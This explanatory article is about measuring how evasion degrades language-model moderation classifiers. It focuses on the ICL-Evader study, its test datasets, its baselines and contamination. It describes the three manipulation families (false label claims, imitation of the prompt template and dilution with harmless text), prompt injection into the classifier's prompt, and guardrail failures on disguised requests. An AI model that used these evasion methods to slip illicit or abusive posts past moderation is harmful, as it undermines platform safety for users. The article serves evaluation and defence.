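# Measuring how far evasion degrades language-model classifiers of sentiment, toxicity and illicit promotion

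## How a language model classifies a post, and what evasion means

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "harmless". Social media companies run classifiers on new posts to decide which ones to remove, hide or pass to a human moderator. Traditionally, developers build a classifier by collecting thousands of posts that people have labelled by hand and training a model on them. They can instead write down the rules, perhaps add a few labelled examples, and give both to a general-purpose large language model together with the post. People who expect their posts to be blocked alter them until they get through. Security researchers call this evasion, and they measure its effect by comparing how well a classifier performs on the original and altered texts.

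Reddit is giving its volunteer moderators a tool called Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a rule they wrote, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). The moderators choose whether the tool sends a suspected violation to them for review or removes it automatically. The older tool searched for particular words and patterns, and Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called it "heavily dependent on brittle keyword matching", according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules*.

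One reason Meta (2026) gave for its own shift is that it expects its newer AI systems to suit areas where adversaries keep changing their tactics, such as illicit drug sales and scams. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models took over roughly half of the company's human moderation requests in 2025. It also reports that Meta trains these models on past decisions by human reviewers, so Meta is not a pure case of the prompt method.

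### From prompt to label

An in-context classifier is a language model that assigns labels using instructions and examples in its prompt (the text it receives), without retraining. The prompt begins with instructions that state the task and the permitted labels. Demonstrations follow, each a sample text with its correct label. Researchers also call these "shots", so a 32-shot classifier has 32 in its prompt and a zero-shot classifier has none. The new text comes last, and the model supplies its label.

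He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, the main worked case in what follows, write the prompt as

P = [t; D; x]

where t is the instructions, D the demonstrations and x the new text, all joined end to end. The predicted label ŷ is then

ŷ = argmax over y in Y of M(y | P)

Here Y is the list of permitted labels, and M(y | P) is the probability that the model M gives to label y as the continuation of prompt P. "Argmax" means the label y with the highest probability. A language model already computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, so the classifying software only has to pick out the probabilities of the permitted labels.

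Suppose a restaurant wants to find the complaints among its reviews. It instructs a language model to answer "positive" or "negative" and includes two demonstrations, "Lovely terrace, quick service" labelled "positive" and "We waited an hour for a table" labelled "negative". The new review is "The soup arrived cold". If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.60 and "positive" 0.15, with the other 0.25 spread over words that are not labels, it classifies the review as "negative". He et al. also rescale the label probabilities to add up to 1, so the confidence score for "negative" is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. In the rare cases where no permitted label is among the model's 50 most likely outputs, they count the prediction as wrong. A platform could instead send such a text to a person.

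The labels in the demonstrations strongly affect the classifier's verdict. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) tested in-context classifiers on illicit promotion, meaning advertisements for things like drugs, weapons and forged documents. When they removed the labels from the demonstrations but kept the texts, the share of harmless texts that the classifier flagged rose from 8% to 42%. They also swapped the two labels, so that illicit texts were labelled "benign" and vice versa. With fewer than 16 demonstrations, the swap hurt performance badly. With 32 or more, the model followed the swapped labels about as well as the true ones, so a prompt with enough demonstrations can override the ordinary meaning of the label words.

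A prompt can also contain a platform's written policy instead of demonstrations. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) combines the instruction, policy and content into one input, and the model outputs a probability for each label. Such policies are long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and more than 26,000 in Meta's. They found rules and examples about equally effective on Bluesky posts, many of which included images. However, using examples made openly downloadable models more than six times slower and roughly tripled the time and expense with commercial ones.

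### Why moderators want the prompt version, and what it exposes

The usual alternative is fine-tuning. Engineers take an existing model and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels on a large set of texts. The weights then encode the policy, so if the policy changes, someone has to relabel the data and train the model again. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that with a prompt, a moderator can in principle edit one sentence instead.

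Putting demonstrations in a prompt also reduces the need for labelled data. Wu and colleagues compared this method with a standard lightweight form of fine-tuning, using the same base model, Mistral 7B. With 200 demonstrations in the prompt, the model labelled 94.4% of the test texts correctly. Fine-tuning reached 95.2% at its best with 4,480 texts, but only 83.1% with 280. Wu and colleagues therefore say that the prompt method performs comparably with 22 times fewer labelled examples (200 rather than 4,480).

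That ratio somewhat overstates how far the method reduces the need for labelling. Wu and colleagues chose the 200 demonstrations separately for each new text, searching a labelled collection, apparently the same 4,480-text training set, for the examples closest in meaning. Each prompt therefore contains fewer examples, but an operator who wanted the same result might still have to label thousands of texts. The stronger evidence that the method needs few labelled texts comes from their tests with randomly selected demonstrations, where performance on the two-way task levelled off at around 16 to 32. Long prompts also take computing time on every post, and Wu and colleagues recommend using the method alongside fast fine-tuned classifiers on platforms that already have them.

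Easy editing also has a drawback, because minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can change the decision on the same post (*Case as Judge*, 2026). Neumann and colleagues conclude that a prompt alone cannot guarantee a model's behavior, even if the prompt resembles a set of hard rules.

The formula's most important weakness for evasion is that the post x and the instructions t reach the model as one stream of text, and a stranger wrote part of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases. A well-built database query keeps commands and data separate, so nothing a user types can run as a command. A language model enforces no such boundary, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark the untrusted text or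 train the model to give their own instructions priority. These measures help, but according to David C they add a distinction that the technology does not inherently have.

A classifier has no tools to misuse and no secrets to leak, so the worst this problem can cause is a wrong label, but that is all an evader wants. With a conventional fine-tuned classifier, the author of a post can try to disguise its content. With an in-context classifier, the author can also write text that interferes with the instructions and demonstrations around the post.

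### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each task has a target class, which the classifier must catch. A text from the target class is a hit if the classifier flags it and a miss otherwise. A harmless text is a false alarm if the classifier flags it and a correct pass otherwise. The following invented counts show a toxicity classifier's results on 200 unaltered posts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
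| Toxic posts | 36 hits | 4 misses | 40 |
| Harmless posts | 8 false alarms | 152 correct passes | 160 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all posts with the right outcome: (36 + 152) / 200 = 94%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved it: 36 / 44 = 82%.
- Recall is the share of target-class posts that the classifier catches: 36 / 40 = 90%. The miss rate is the remainder, 10%.
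- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged: 8 / 160 = 5%.

Now suppose the people who wrote the 40 toxic posts alter them, and the classifier catches only 10. Recall falls from 90% to 25%. The false positive rate stays at 5% because the harmless posts are unchanged. Accuracy falls only from 94% to 81%, which could look like a modest decline, but a classifier that flagged nothing would still score 80%. Evasion moves posts from the hit cell to the miss cell and doesn't change the second row of the table, which is why He and colleagues measure it by recall on the target class.

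Precision and recall can differ widely in real systems. On 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that the platform's deployed moderation system had a precision of 100% and a recall of 12%. Human annotators judged everything it flagged to be unsafe, but it missed nearly nine in ten of the unsafe posts. The best language model in their comparison, with the full policy in its prompt, had a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%. Many researchers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. Bluesky's system scored 0.22 and the language model 0.60. Whether the language model is an improvement depends on how a platform weighs missing unsafe posts against taking down innocent ones.

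In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the two best classifiers were less than one percentage point apart in accuracy but made a different mix of errors. The in-context classifier wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless texts and missed 5.3% of illicit ones, while the fine-tuned classifier wrongly flagged 8.2% and missed 1.2%. Despite their "comparable performance", the in-context classifier missed illicit texts more than four times as often, before any attempt to evade either system.

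### Evasion, poisoning and jailbreaks

Evasion means altering a text so that a classifier misses what it should catch. The altered text must still contain something to catch. Someone who deletes the insult from an insulting post has complied with a rule against insults, and a classifier that then passes the post has made no error.

An evasion attack takes place while the classifier is in use, and the attacker controls only the text being classified. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, so the model is faulty before it classifies any posts. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sort attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, and list evasion and poisoning separately. The distinction is slightly less clear for in-context classification,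 because the demonstrations partly serve as training data. Someone who slipped mislabelled examples into the collection from which an operator draws demonstrations would be doing something close to poisoning, although no training takes place. Evasion, as used here, leaves the operator's instructions and demonstrations unchanged.

A jailbreak, unlike evasion, aims to make a model write material that its developer meant it to refuse. The two may use similar tricks of wording, but they are measured differently. To score a jailbreak, someone has to judge whether a free-form answer is harmful. An evasion test has a short list of possible outputs and a known correct one, so a program can count the errors. The hard part of an evasion test is judging whether the altered input still belongs to its original class.

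In-context classifiers do not fit neatly into the existing categories. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion under predictive AI. They list prompt injection, in which a model treats planted text as an instruction, under generative AI. An in-context classifier is a generative model used for prediction, so a single altered post can be both evasion and prompt injection.

In January 2026, He and colleagues, most of them at the University of Science and Technology of China and Shandong University, released *ICL-Evader*, which studies exactly this combination. One of them, Xianghang Mi, is also an author of *Seeing the Unseen*, so the case for the method and the attack on it come partly from the same laboratory. The study covers three two-label tasks. The target class is negative text in sentiment analysis, toxic text in toxicity classification, and text advertising illegal goods or services in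 illicit promotion classification. He and colleagues wanted tasks that were widely used in earlier research and that give someone a strong reason to evade. Sentiment fits the second criterion least well. They argue that platforms often want to filter out negative texts, but an unfavourable review breaks no rule on most sites. Their main target is a 32-shot classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small, openly downloadable model, and they run more limited tests on the much larger DeepSeek V3.1. They compare their manipulations with four older methods that alter individual words or characters, report recall losses of up to 95.3 percentage points, and test several defences.

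The manipulations fall into three families, which the study calls Fake Claim (false statements about the text's own label), Template (imitation of the prompt's layout) and Needle-in-a-Haystack (dilution with harmless text). Imitating the layout makes sense only against a classifier that receives its instructions and the post as a single text. An evader could try dilution on any classifier that assigns one label to a whole text.

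## The test data for the three tasks

He and colleagues took 4,360 texts for sentiment, 5,000 for toxicity and 5,600 for illicit promotion from existing research collections. About half of each set belongs to the target class. They kept one fifth of the toxicity and illicit-promotion texts for testing and drew demonstrations from the rest. This leaves about 500 toxic and 560 illicit texts for measuring recall, so each text accounts for about 0.2 percentage points.

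The drop in recall on a test set may be a poor guide to the drop on a real platform if the test texts are milder, shorter or plainer than the posts people try to get past it. The three test sets differ a good deal in how closely they resemble such posts, because people wrote the texts for different reasons and the labellers answered different questions about them.

### Sentiment: sentences from film reviews

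The sentiment texts come from SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The treebank uses a dataset that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published in 2005, which contains 10,662 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. They gave each snippet the label of the whole review, so the label reflected the reviewer's opinion of the film.

In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) replaced those labels with readers' judgements. They used software to split the snippets into 11,855 sentences, and the sentences into 215,154 phrases of every length down to single words. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each phrase on a 25-position slider that started at neutral. The workers saw the phrases in random order so that the words following a phrase in its review would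 not influence its rating. A "negative" label therefore means readers found the wording negative, whatever the reviewer thought of the film.

Socher and colleagues noticed that readers could consider many of the full sentences and most of the short phrases neutral. SST-2 leaves out the neutral texts and, according to He and colleagues, has 70,000 entries, so most of them must be phrases. Their test probably used complete sentences, however, because one fifth of 4,360 is 872, the exact size of SST-2's standard validation set, and their scores on unaltered texts fit that set's 428 negative and 444 positive sentences.

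SST-2 is a customary test of evasion, although few reviewers have a motive to evade. Researchers use it partly because the texts are short and public, and a reader can judge them without a policy manual. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), an early study of altered film reviews, 20 volunteers labelled the sentiment of 100 altered texts, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. SST-2 has also been in use for more than a decade, so researchers can compare a new attack or defence with many older ones.

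Researchers may also study altered texts for reasons unrelated to security, such as finding out what a model relies on when it assigns a label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) urges researchers to state which motive they have, since security and scientific motives call for different metrics. SST-2 suits the scientific motive well because it can show that added text interferes with an in-context classifier's reading of a sentence whose sentiment was clear. It is much weaker as evidence about security, because nobody knows whether people who write abusive or illegal posts could add such text and still get what they want from the post. ICL-Evader's largest recall drop is on SST-2.

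The same amount of added text makes up a larger share of a one-sentence review than of a long post, so results on SST-2 may not carry over to longer texts.

### Toxicity: the Jigsaw comments

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran three competitions between 2017 and 2020 in which entrants built classifiers of toxic comments. The first used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the second used comments from Civil Comments, a commenting service for news sites. The third added comments in languages other than English. He et al. pooled texts from all three to get 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic comments. This is a small sample, as the competitions released well over a million labelled comments. It is also artificially balanced, since only about one in ten comments in the first competition's training data was toxic.

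Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion. Raters must therefore predict how a comment would affect other people, and the definition covers much that many platforms allow. The single label "toxic" applies both to threats, whose posters have a strong reason to evade a classifier, and to sarcastic put-downs, whose posters may have none.

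Raters often disagreed about whether a comment was toxic. For the second competition, Jigsaw published the share of raters who called each comment toxic, and labeled a comment toxic if the share was at least half. He and colleagues used these yes-or-no labels, which don't distinguish a comment that five of ten raters found toxic from one that all ten did.

Disagreement among raters can distort an evasion test. Suppose six of ten raters call a comment toxic, but only four would after a slight alteration. If the classifier then labels the altered comment non-toxic, this counts as a successful evasion, although most raters would agree with the classifier. Comments that all raters called toxic are more reliable test data, since a small change is unlikely to reverse the majority. Researchers who keep the share of raters who called each comment toxic could report the drop in recall separately for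 unanimous and disputed comments, showing how much of it comes from each group.

The Jigsaw data come closer to a real moderation problem than SST-2, because they contain comments that real people posted and that moderators might want to remove. But most of the writers probably weren't trying to evade a language-model classifier, so researchers can use the data to test what happens when they alter ordinary abuse, but not to learn how abusive people would alter it themselves.

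### Illicit promotion: search results and tweets

The illicit-promotion texts come from people with a commercial motive to evade detection. *ICL-Evader* combines two collections of these texts, one from search engines and one from Twitter. Xianghang Mi, a co-author of the paper, also worked on both collections.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion*, studied advertisers who exploit the reputation of well-known websites. Many sites repeat a visitor's search term or similar text on the page. The advertisers use this to make a page display their advertisement, which search engines then list under the trusted site's name. The researchers searched Google, Bing, Baidu and Sogou in two periods between November 2022 and December 2023 and found 11,957,205 distinct texts of such advertisements. About 72% promoted sex services, gambling or fake certificates,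 and 0.16% promoted weapons.

A classifier counted the illicit texts. People labelled only 3,767 texts by hand, 2,299 as illicit and 1,468 as benign, and the researchers trained the classifier on four fifths of these. On the remaining fifth, about 95% of the texts it flagged were illicit. If that rate held for the whole collection, more than half a million texts in it would be wrongly flagged. The hand-labelled texts are therefore the sounder basis for a test.

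To count as illicit, a text had to promote goods or services, "especially illicit ones", have a meaning that did not fit the surrounding website, and differ clearly from what that part of the site was meant to display. An in-context classifier that receives only the text cannot check the last two conditions, because they concern the page on which the text appeared. The first condition does not strictly require the goods to be illegal, so an advertisement for something legal in most countries could qualify if it appeared where it did not belong.

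The benign texts were ordinary cases of a website repeating a visitor's words. Wu, Xue and colleagues observed that these texts were usually much shorter than the advertisements and seldom contained contact details or decorative symbols. Their chosen classifier used only hand-designed features of this sort, and it caught 98% of the illicit texts in their test. A classifier with high recall on this material may therefore have recognised the format of an advertisement rather than an illegal offer.

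The Twitter collection has a different kind of harmless text: posts that had looked like candidates for illicit promotion but turned out to be benign. The collection comes from *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), for which the researchers scanned more than 53 million tweets up to April 2023 and, again using a classifier, counted 12,401,082 that promoted illicit goods or services. Two people independently labelled the 8,408 illicit and 4,773 benign posts used to build the classifier, agreeing more than 90% of the time and settling the rest between them. The researchers deliberately chose near misses as the benign posts, reasoning that they lie closer to the boundary between the classes and so make a classifier more robust.

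Near misses make a test harder than everyday moderation. On a random sample of Twitter traffic, Wang and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged only 0.12% of harmless tweets. Half the benign texts in the merged test set come from this source, so the false positive rate on that set will probably be higher than on a platform's ordinary posts.

#### How the two collections became one test set

In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu and colleagues merged 9,352 illicit and 4,395 benign texts from the two sources and resampled them into four equal groups.

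| | Search results | Twitter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 1,400 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Benign | 1,400 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Total | 2,800 | 2,800 | 5,600 |

He and colleagues report the same totals from the same two sources, and the same split of four parts for demonstrations and one for testing, so the two studies probably share a dataset. They add that they inspected texts by hand to remove labelling errors. Because the groups are equal in size, a classifier cannot infer a text's label from its source. If most of the illicit texts had come from Twitter and most of the benign ones from search engines, a classifier could have scored well by recognising tweets.

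The two original studies had used different lists of categories, which *Seeing the Unseen* reduced to 12:

- pornography and sex services
- surrogacy
- gambling
- drugs
- weapons
- data theft
- money laundering
- deceptive advertising services
- counterfeits, including forged documents and fake accounts
- hacking
- fraud
- everything else

Hacking and fraud have no counterpart in the Twitter list. Surrogacy and gambling are legal in some countries and illegal in others. Wang and colleagues kept both partly because the posts often targeted places that ban them. For example, 68% of the surrogacy posts were in Chinese, and China prohibits surrogacy. A language model trained mainly on American sources might reasonably classify such an advertisement as lawful, which would count as a miss even though no evasion was involved.

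The texts are in many languages. Of the hand-labelled tweets, 41% were in English and 35% in Chinese. *Seeing the Unseen* drew a separate set of 6,500 texts from the same two sources to test sorting by category, and 68.3% of those were in Chinese and 19.9% in English. If the two-label set has a similar mix, comparisons between ICL-Evader's three tasks are harder to interpret. SST-2 is entirely in English, so a difference in recall drop between sentiment and illicit promotion could come from the language of the texts as much as from their subject.

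#### "Clean" texts that were already evasive

Many of the tweets were already attempts at evasion. Wang and colleagues examined 500 posts from each category and found that the advertisers used insider vocabulary, borrowed popular hashtags, or moved the message from the main text into a picture or username. Wu, Xue and colleagues likewise found search-result texts with contact details disguised to prevent automatic extraction. Many of the illicit texts therefore contained evasion before He and colleagues altered them, so the drop in recall on this task measures the effect of adding a second layer.

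Some posts carry their message outside the main text. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the text is an innocent English sentence, while the username and pictures advertise forged certificates. A person who sees the whole post will call it illicit, but a classifier that receives only the sentence has no evidence that it is. Any such posts left in the data after the manual inspection would lower the classifier's recall before an attack begins.

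Despite these problems, this set is the most relevant of the three to security. The people who wrote the posts wanted customers and had to get past moderators to reach them. The posts also cover a range of goods and languages that researchers would not have invented.

### An alternative from the dark web

Another source of illicit text is the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models* (Tran, Nguyen and Wilson, 2026) used DUTA10K, a collection of dark-web pages from the University of León in Spain. It has 10,367 entries in more than 20 languages, about 85% of them in English. The study used 4,178 of these entries and took their illicit or non-illicit labels from the collection's own records. It also used 40 of the finer types into which those records sort the pages.

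Tran and colleagues kept the natural imbalance, with illicit pages in the minority, which can make accuracy misleading. BERT, an older language model that they fine-tuned for the task, labelled 84% of the test pages correctly, but its recall, averaged over the two classes, was only 57%. A model that gave every page the same label would get 50% on that measure. The balanced set in ICL-Evader avoids this problem, but no platform has such an even mix of content. Wang and colleagues counted between 2.7% and 4.8% of the tweets in their daily samples as illicit.

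The dark-web pages are poorly suited to studying evasion because their sellers have less need to disguise what they offer. A seller who runs a dark-web site decides what appears on it, whereas a tweet advertising drugs has to get past Twitter's moderation. Tran and colleagues note that they did not test robustness to deliberate evasion and that sellers' language changes over time. Their data can show whether a model recognises plainly worded illegal trade, and a comparison with the Twitter data might indicate how much harder disguised trade is to recognise.

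### Texts that had already escaped a moderator

Researchers who alter ordinary texts can run both versions of each text through the classifier and attribute any difference in the results to the alteration. However, the alterations they choose may have little in common with what people do on platforms. Evasive posts collected from platforms contain techniques that people actually use, but there is usually no clean version of each post for comparison.

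In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, collected 5,002 such posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Every post had escaped the platform's moderation before users reported it. The researchers then used a language model to select the posts that showed signs of rewriting or evasion.

Five professional moderators labelled the remaining posts. Two labelled each post independently and a third checked the result. They recorded the type of violation, the technique, and, in plain words, what the post really meant. The violations fall into five groups: advertising that diverts customers elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. The recorded meaning partly makes up for the missing clean version. Jian and colleagues use the posts as starting points for further rewriting against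 current language models.

The way they collected the posts determines what one can conclude from them. Imagine that people submit 1,000 evasive posts to a platform. Its moderation system catches 900 and misses 100. Users report 40 of those, and the screening model recognises 35 as evasive. The dataset then contains 35 posts out of 1,000, and each step has removed a particular kind:

- The 900 posts that the system caught are missing, so the dataset cannot show how often evasion succeeds. The platform's own system has a miss rate of 100% on it by construction.
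- The 60 posts that nobody reported are missing as well. Some may have been too cryptic for ordinary users to understand, and others may have reached only willing customers, who had no reason to complain.
- The last five are missing because the screening model did not notice the evasion. They may be among the most interesting, since they fooled a language model as well as the platform.

One benefit of using reported posts is that somebody understood each post well enough to object to it, which suggests that the disguise did not hide its harmful meaning.

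This selection also makes comparisons between classifiers unfair. Suppose an engineer tests a new classifier on the 35 posts and it catches 15. The existing system caught none of them, so the new one looks much better. But the new classifier might miss 200 of the 900 posts that the existing system caught, and none of those 900 are in the dataset. A fair comparison needs a sample of everything people submitted, including what the platform blocked.

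The Twitter collection has a milder form of the same problem. Wang and colleagues could find only posts that were on the site when they searched, so they missed any that Twitter had already blocked or deleted. Their sample therefore leans towards posts that Twitter was slow to remove. When they later revisited samples of the posts, more than 90% were still up about two months after publication, but only 21% of the oldest group, then six months old, remained.

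EvoHarmBench contains no harmless posts, so, as Jian and colleagues caution, it cannot measure false alarms. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score. They say in one place that they will release the full data and in another that they will withhold the raw posts. Withholding the posts would make it harder for outsiders to check the labels, but it would help keep them out of future models' training data.

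### Whether the models have seen the test

Language models are trained on text from the internet, which may include published test sets and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. SST-2 has been public since 2013 and the first Jigsaw comments since 2017, so any recent model could have been trained on them. The labels on the illicit-promotion texts have been available for a much shorter time. Meta has not published the training texts of Llama 3.1, the model behind ICL-Evader's main classifier, so outsiders cannot check whether they include any of these test sets.

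Contamination could bias the measured drop in recall in either direction. A model that has memorised SST-2 will have inflated recall on the unaltered sentences. If an alteration prevents the model from matching a sentence to its memorised label, recall falls further than it would on fresh texts, and the test overstates the attack's effect. If the altered text still resembles the original closely enough, the model may produce the memorised label anyway, and the test then understates the effect.

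Classifiers can be much less accurate on new test material than on material that is already public. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that check what people ask a chatbot and block harmful requests. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell from 56.2% to 49.7%.

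The public and new sets have different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts, and one has to allow for this before asking about contamination. The public set had about 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set had about 135 harmful and 10 harmless. (These counts are approximate because Young's breakdown by source does not quite add up to the stated total.) A model that lets almost everything through will get most of the 500 harmless prompts right and score respectably on the public set, but it will fail on the new set, where nearly every prompt is harmful.

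This accounts for most of the fall in some models. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B went from 51.1% to 24.8%, but a calculation from Young's overall figures for harmful and harmless prompts shows that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and about 19% of the harmful new ones. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the same calculation gives about 91% and 30%, so its fall needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is that the new prompts are harder. Many public prompts state their harmful purpose outright, whereas Young wrote the new ones to sound like legitimate professional requests. The ten models' combined error rate was 96.8% on those that imitated business communication. Young acknowledges that this approach may have favoured styles likely to succeed. Difficulty also varies widely among the public prompts. The combined error rate was between 9% and 28% across the categories of JailbreakBench,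 a standard set of harmful requests, and 57% on a collection of prompts that people had used against chatbots. Both sets were public, so scores can differ widely even when all the prompts were available for training.

The pattern across models also fits contamination. The three models that did best on the public prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B, WildGuard-7B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, all fell by at least 37 points on the new ones. Models that had trained on the public prompts would behave like this, but so would models that were good at spotting open requests for harm and poor at spotting disguised ones. A model that catches only 22% of harmful prompts also has little room to fall. Young concedes that the study cannot prove contamination. The new prompts were certainly harder, and contamination may also have contributed to the drop.

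A better test would keep the difficulty constant. Researchers could write new prompts by the same method as the public ones, have people confirm that the two sets are equally explicit, and compare the scores. They could also compare models that finished training before a dataset appeared with similar models that finished afterwards. For SST-2, they could collect a few hundred sentences from reviews of films released after the model's training ended and label them with the same kind of slider.

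Young's prompts were requests that a chatbot should either answer or refuse, whereas moderators judge posts that people have written for each other. The figures therefore do not estimate how much worse a toxicity or illicit-promotion classifier would perform on fresh posts, but they are a good reason to include fresh posts in the test data.

### The datasets compared

| Dataset | Source of the texts | Who labelled them | What the target label means | Size and balance | Can show about evasion | Cannot show |
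|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | Film reviews in English | Three crowd workers per phrase | Readers find the wording negative | 4,360 used, about half negative | Whether an alteration disturbs the classifier's reading of a simple text | What people with a motive to evade would do or gain |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | Online comments | Crowd raters, who often disagreed | Rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone away | 5,000 used, half toxic | The effect of altering ordinary abuse | How abusive users alter their own posts |
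| Illicit promotion | Search results and tweets, largely in Chinese and English | Researchers in the two original studies | Promotes forbidden goods or services, partly judged by context | 5,600, half illicit | The effect of further alteration on real and often disguised advertisements | The effect on advertisements free of earlier evasion |
| DUTA10K | Dark-web pages, about 85% in English | Taken from the collection's records | The page's content is illicit | 4,178 used, illicit in the minority | Recognition of illegal trade with less need for disguise | Resistance to evasion, which the 2026 study did not test |
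| EvoHarmBench | Chinese posts that escaped moderation and that users reported | Two professional moderators per post, with a third checking | Breaks platform rules in disguised form | 5,002, all harmful | Which techniques have worked on real platforms | How often evasion succeeds, or how many false alarms a classifier raises |
| Guardrail prompts | Requests to chatbots, 1,300 public and 145 new | Existing public labels, and experts for the new prompts | The chatbot should refuse | 1,445, about 65% harmful | How far scores on public prompts can differ from scores on new ones | Whether contamination caused the difference, or how classifiers treat posts |

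## Scoring the classifier before any attack

A classifier's recall on clean texts caps the loss that an evasion test can measure. A classifier that catches 60% of toxic posts before an attack can lose at most 60 percentage points of recall, while one that catches 95% can lose up to 95. The measured loss therefore depends partly on how researchers set up the classifier. For an in-context classifier, that setup includes the model, the demonstrations and their order, the label names, the instructions, and the rule for turning the model's output into a label.

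### ICL-Evader's baseline

He and colleagues first looked for a strong setting by testing three openly downloadable models with about 7 billion parameters (weights): Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model classified the texts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 randomly chosen demonstrations. Performance usually peaked at around 16 to 32 demonstrations, and no model was best on all three tasks. More demonstrations also tended to reduce false positives, particularly on illicit promotion. They chose Llama 3.1 8B with 32 demonstrations.

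They ran a similar search for DeepSeek V3.1, which did best with no demonstrations, probably because a more capable model gains less from them. The two models scored as follows on clean texts.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 95.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.5% | 97.9% | 8.8% |
| Toxicity | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 88.4% | 7.6% |
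| Toxicity | DeepSeek V3.1 | 88.4% | 84.0% | 7.2% |
| Illicit promotion | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.9% | 95.7% | 13.4% |
| Illicit promotion | DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.6% | 74.8% | 6.5% |

He and colleagues label both models' scores as 32-shot, but they also found that DeepSeek did best with no examples, so the DeepSeek scores could come from either setting.

The largest gap in recall between Llama and DeepSeek is on illicit promotion. Of about 560 illicit texts, Llama missed roughly 24 and DeepSeek roughly 141. If a manipulation hid all of these texts from both models, Llama's recall would fall by 95.7 points and DeepSeek's by only 74.8, so DeepSeek would look more robust although neither model caught anything. Chance cannot explain a gap this wide, since with 560 texts it would shift a recall of 75% by only about 3.6 points either way. The 4.4-point gap on toxicity is much closer to what chance could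 produce.

DeepSeek also flagged about half as many harmless texts as Llama on this task, so part of the difference is that it was less likely to label any text illicit. On sentiment, DeepSeek flagged more texts than Llama, with higher recall and more false positives, but the two models' accuracies were almost identical.

If the DeepSeek scores are zero-shot, the lack of demonstrations may explain the model's low recall on illicit promotion. *Seeing the Unseen* tested Mistral on each category of illicit promotion separately, first with no demonstrations and then with 64, including some from that category. Recall rose from 51% to 94% on fraud, from 69% to 96% on data theft and from 66% to 94% on weapons. The demonstrations show what the labellers counted as illicit, which an instruction that merely mentions illicit goods does not specify.

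Examples from other categories helped less reliably, raising recall to 88% on fraud but lowering it from 73% to 63% on deceptive advertising services.

Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following directions, also matters. Wu and colleagues compared Llama, Mistral and Qwen with and without it, and the tuned version did better in all three. The name "Llama 3.1 8B" normally refers to the untuned version, so He and colleagues may have had a stronger baseline available in the same family.

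### Which demonstrations, and in what order

Two 32-shot classifiers can have entirely different demonstrations in their prompts. To average out the effect of which demonstrations were chosen, Wu and colleagues repeated their random selections with ten seeds (numbers that determine what a random draw picks). On the two-label task, Mistral, Llama and Qwen improved steadily up to 32 demonstrations, while Microsoft's two Phi-3 models fluctuated with few demonstrations and then improved sharply between 16 and 32. On a 13-category task, no model had levelled off even at 128 demonstrations.

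The number of examples that helps also varies between datasets. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women), found that gains levelled off at around 5 to 15 examples. Using a number taken from an earlier study may therefore give a weak baseline.

Wu and colleagues also compared choosing demonstrations at random, by the words they share with the new text, and by how close they are to it in meaning. The last two methods beat random selection at almost every number of demonstrations. Their advantage was largest with eight or fewer, where random selection gave unstable scores, and it narrowed from 32 upwards.

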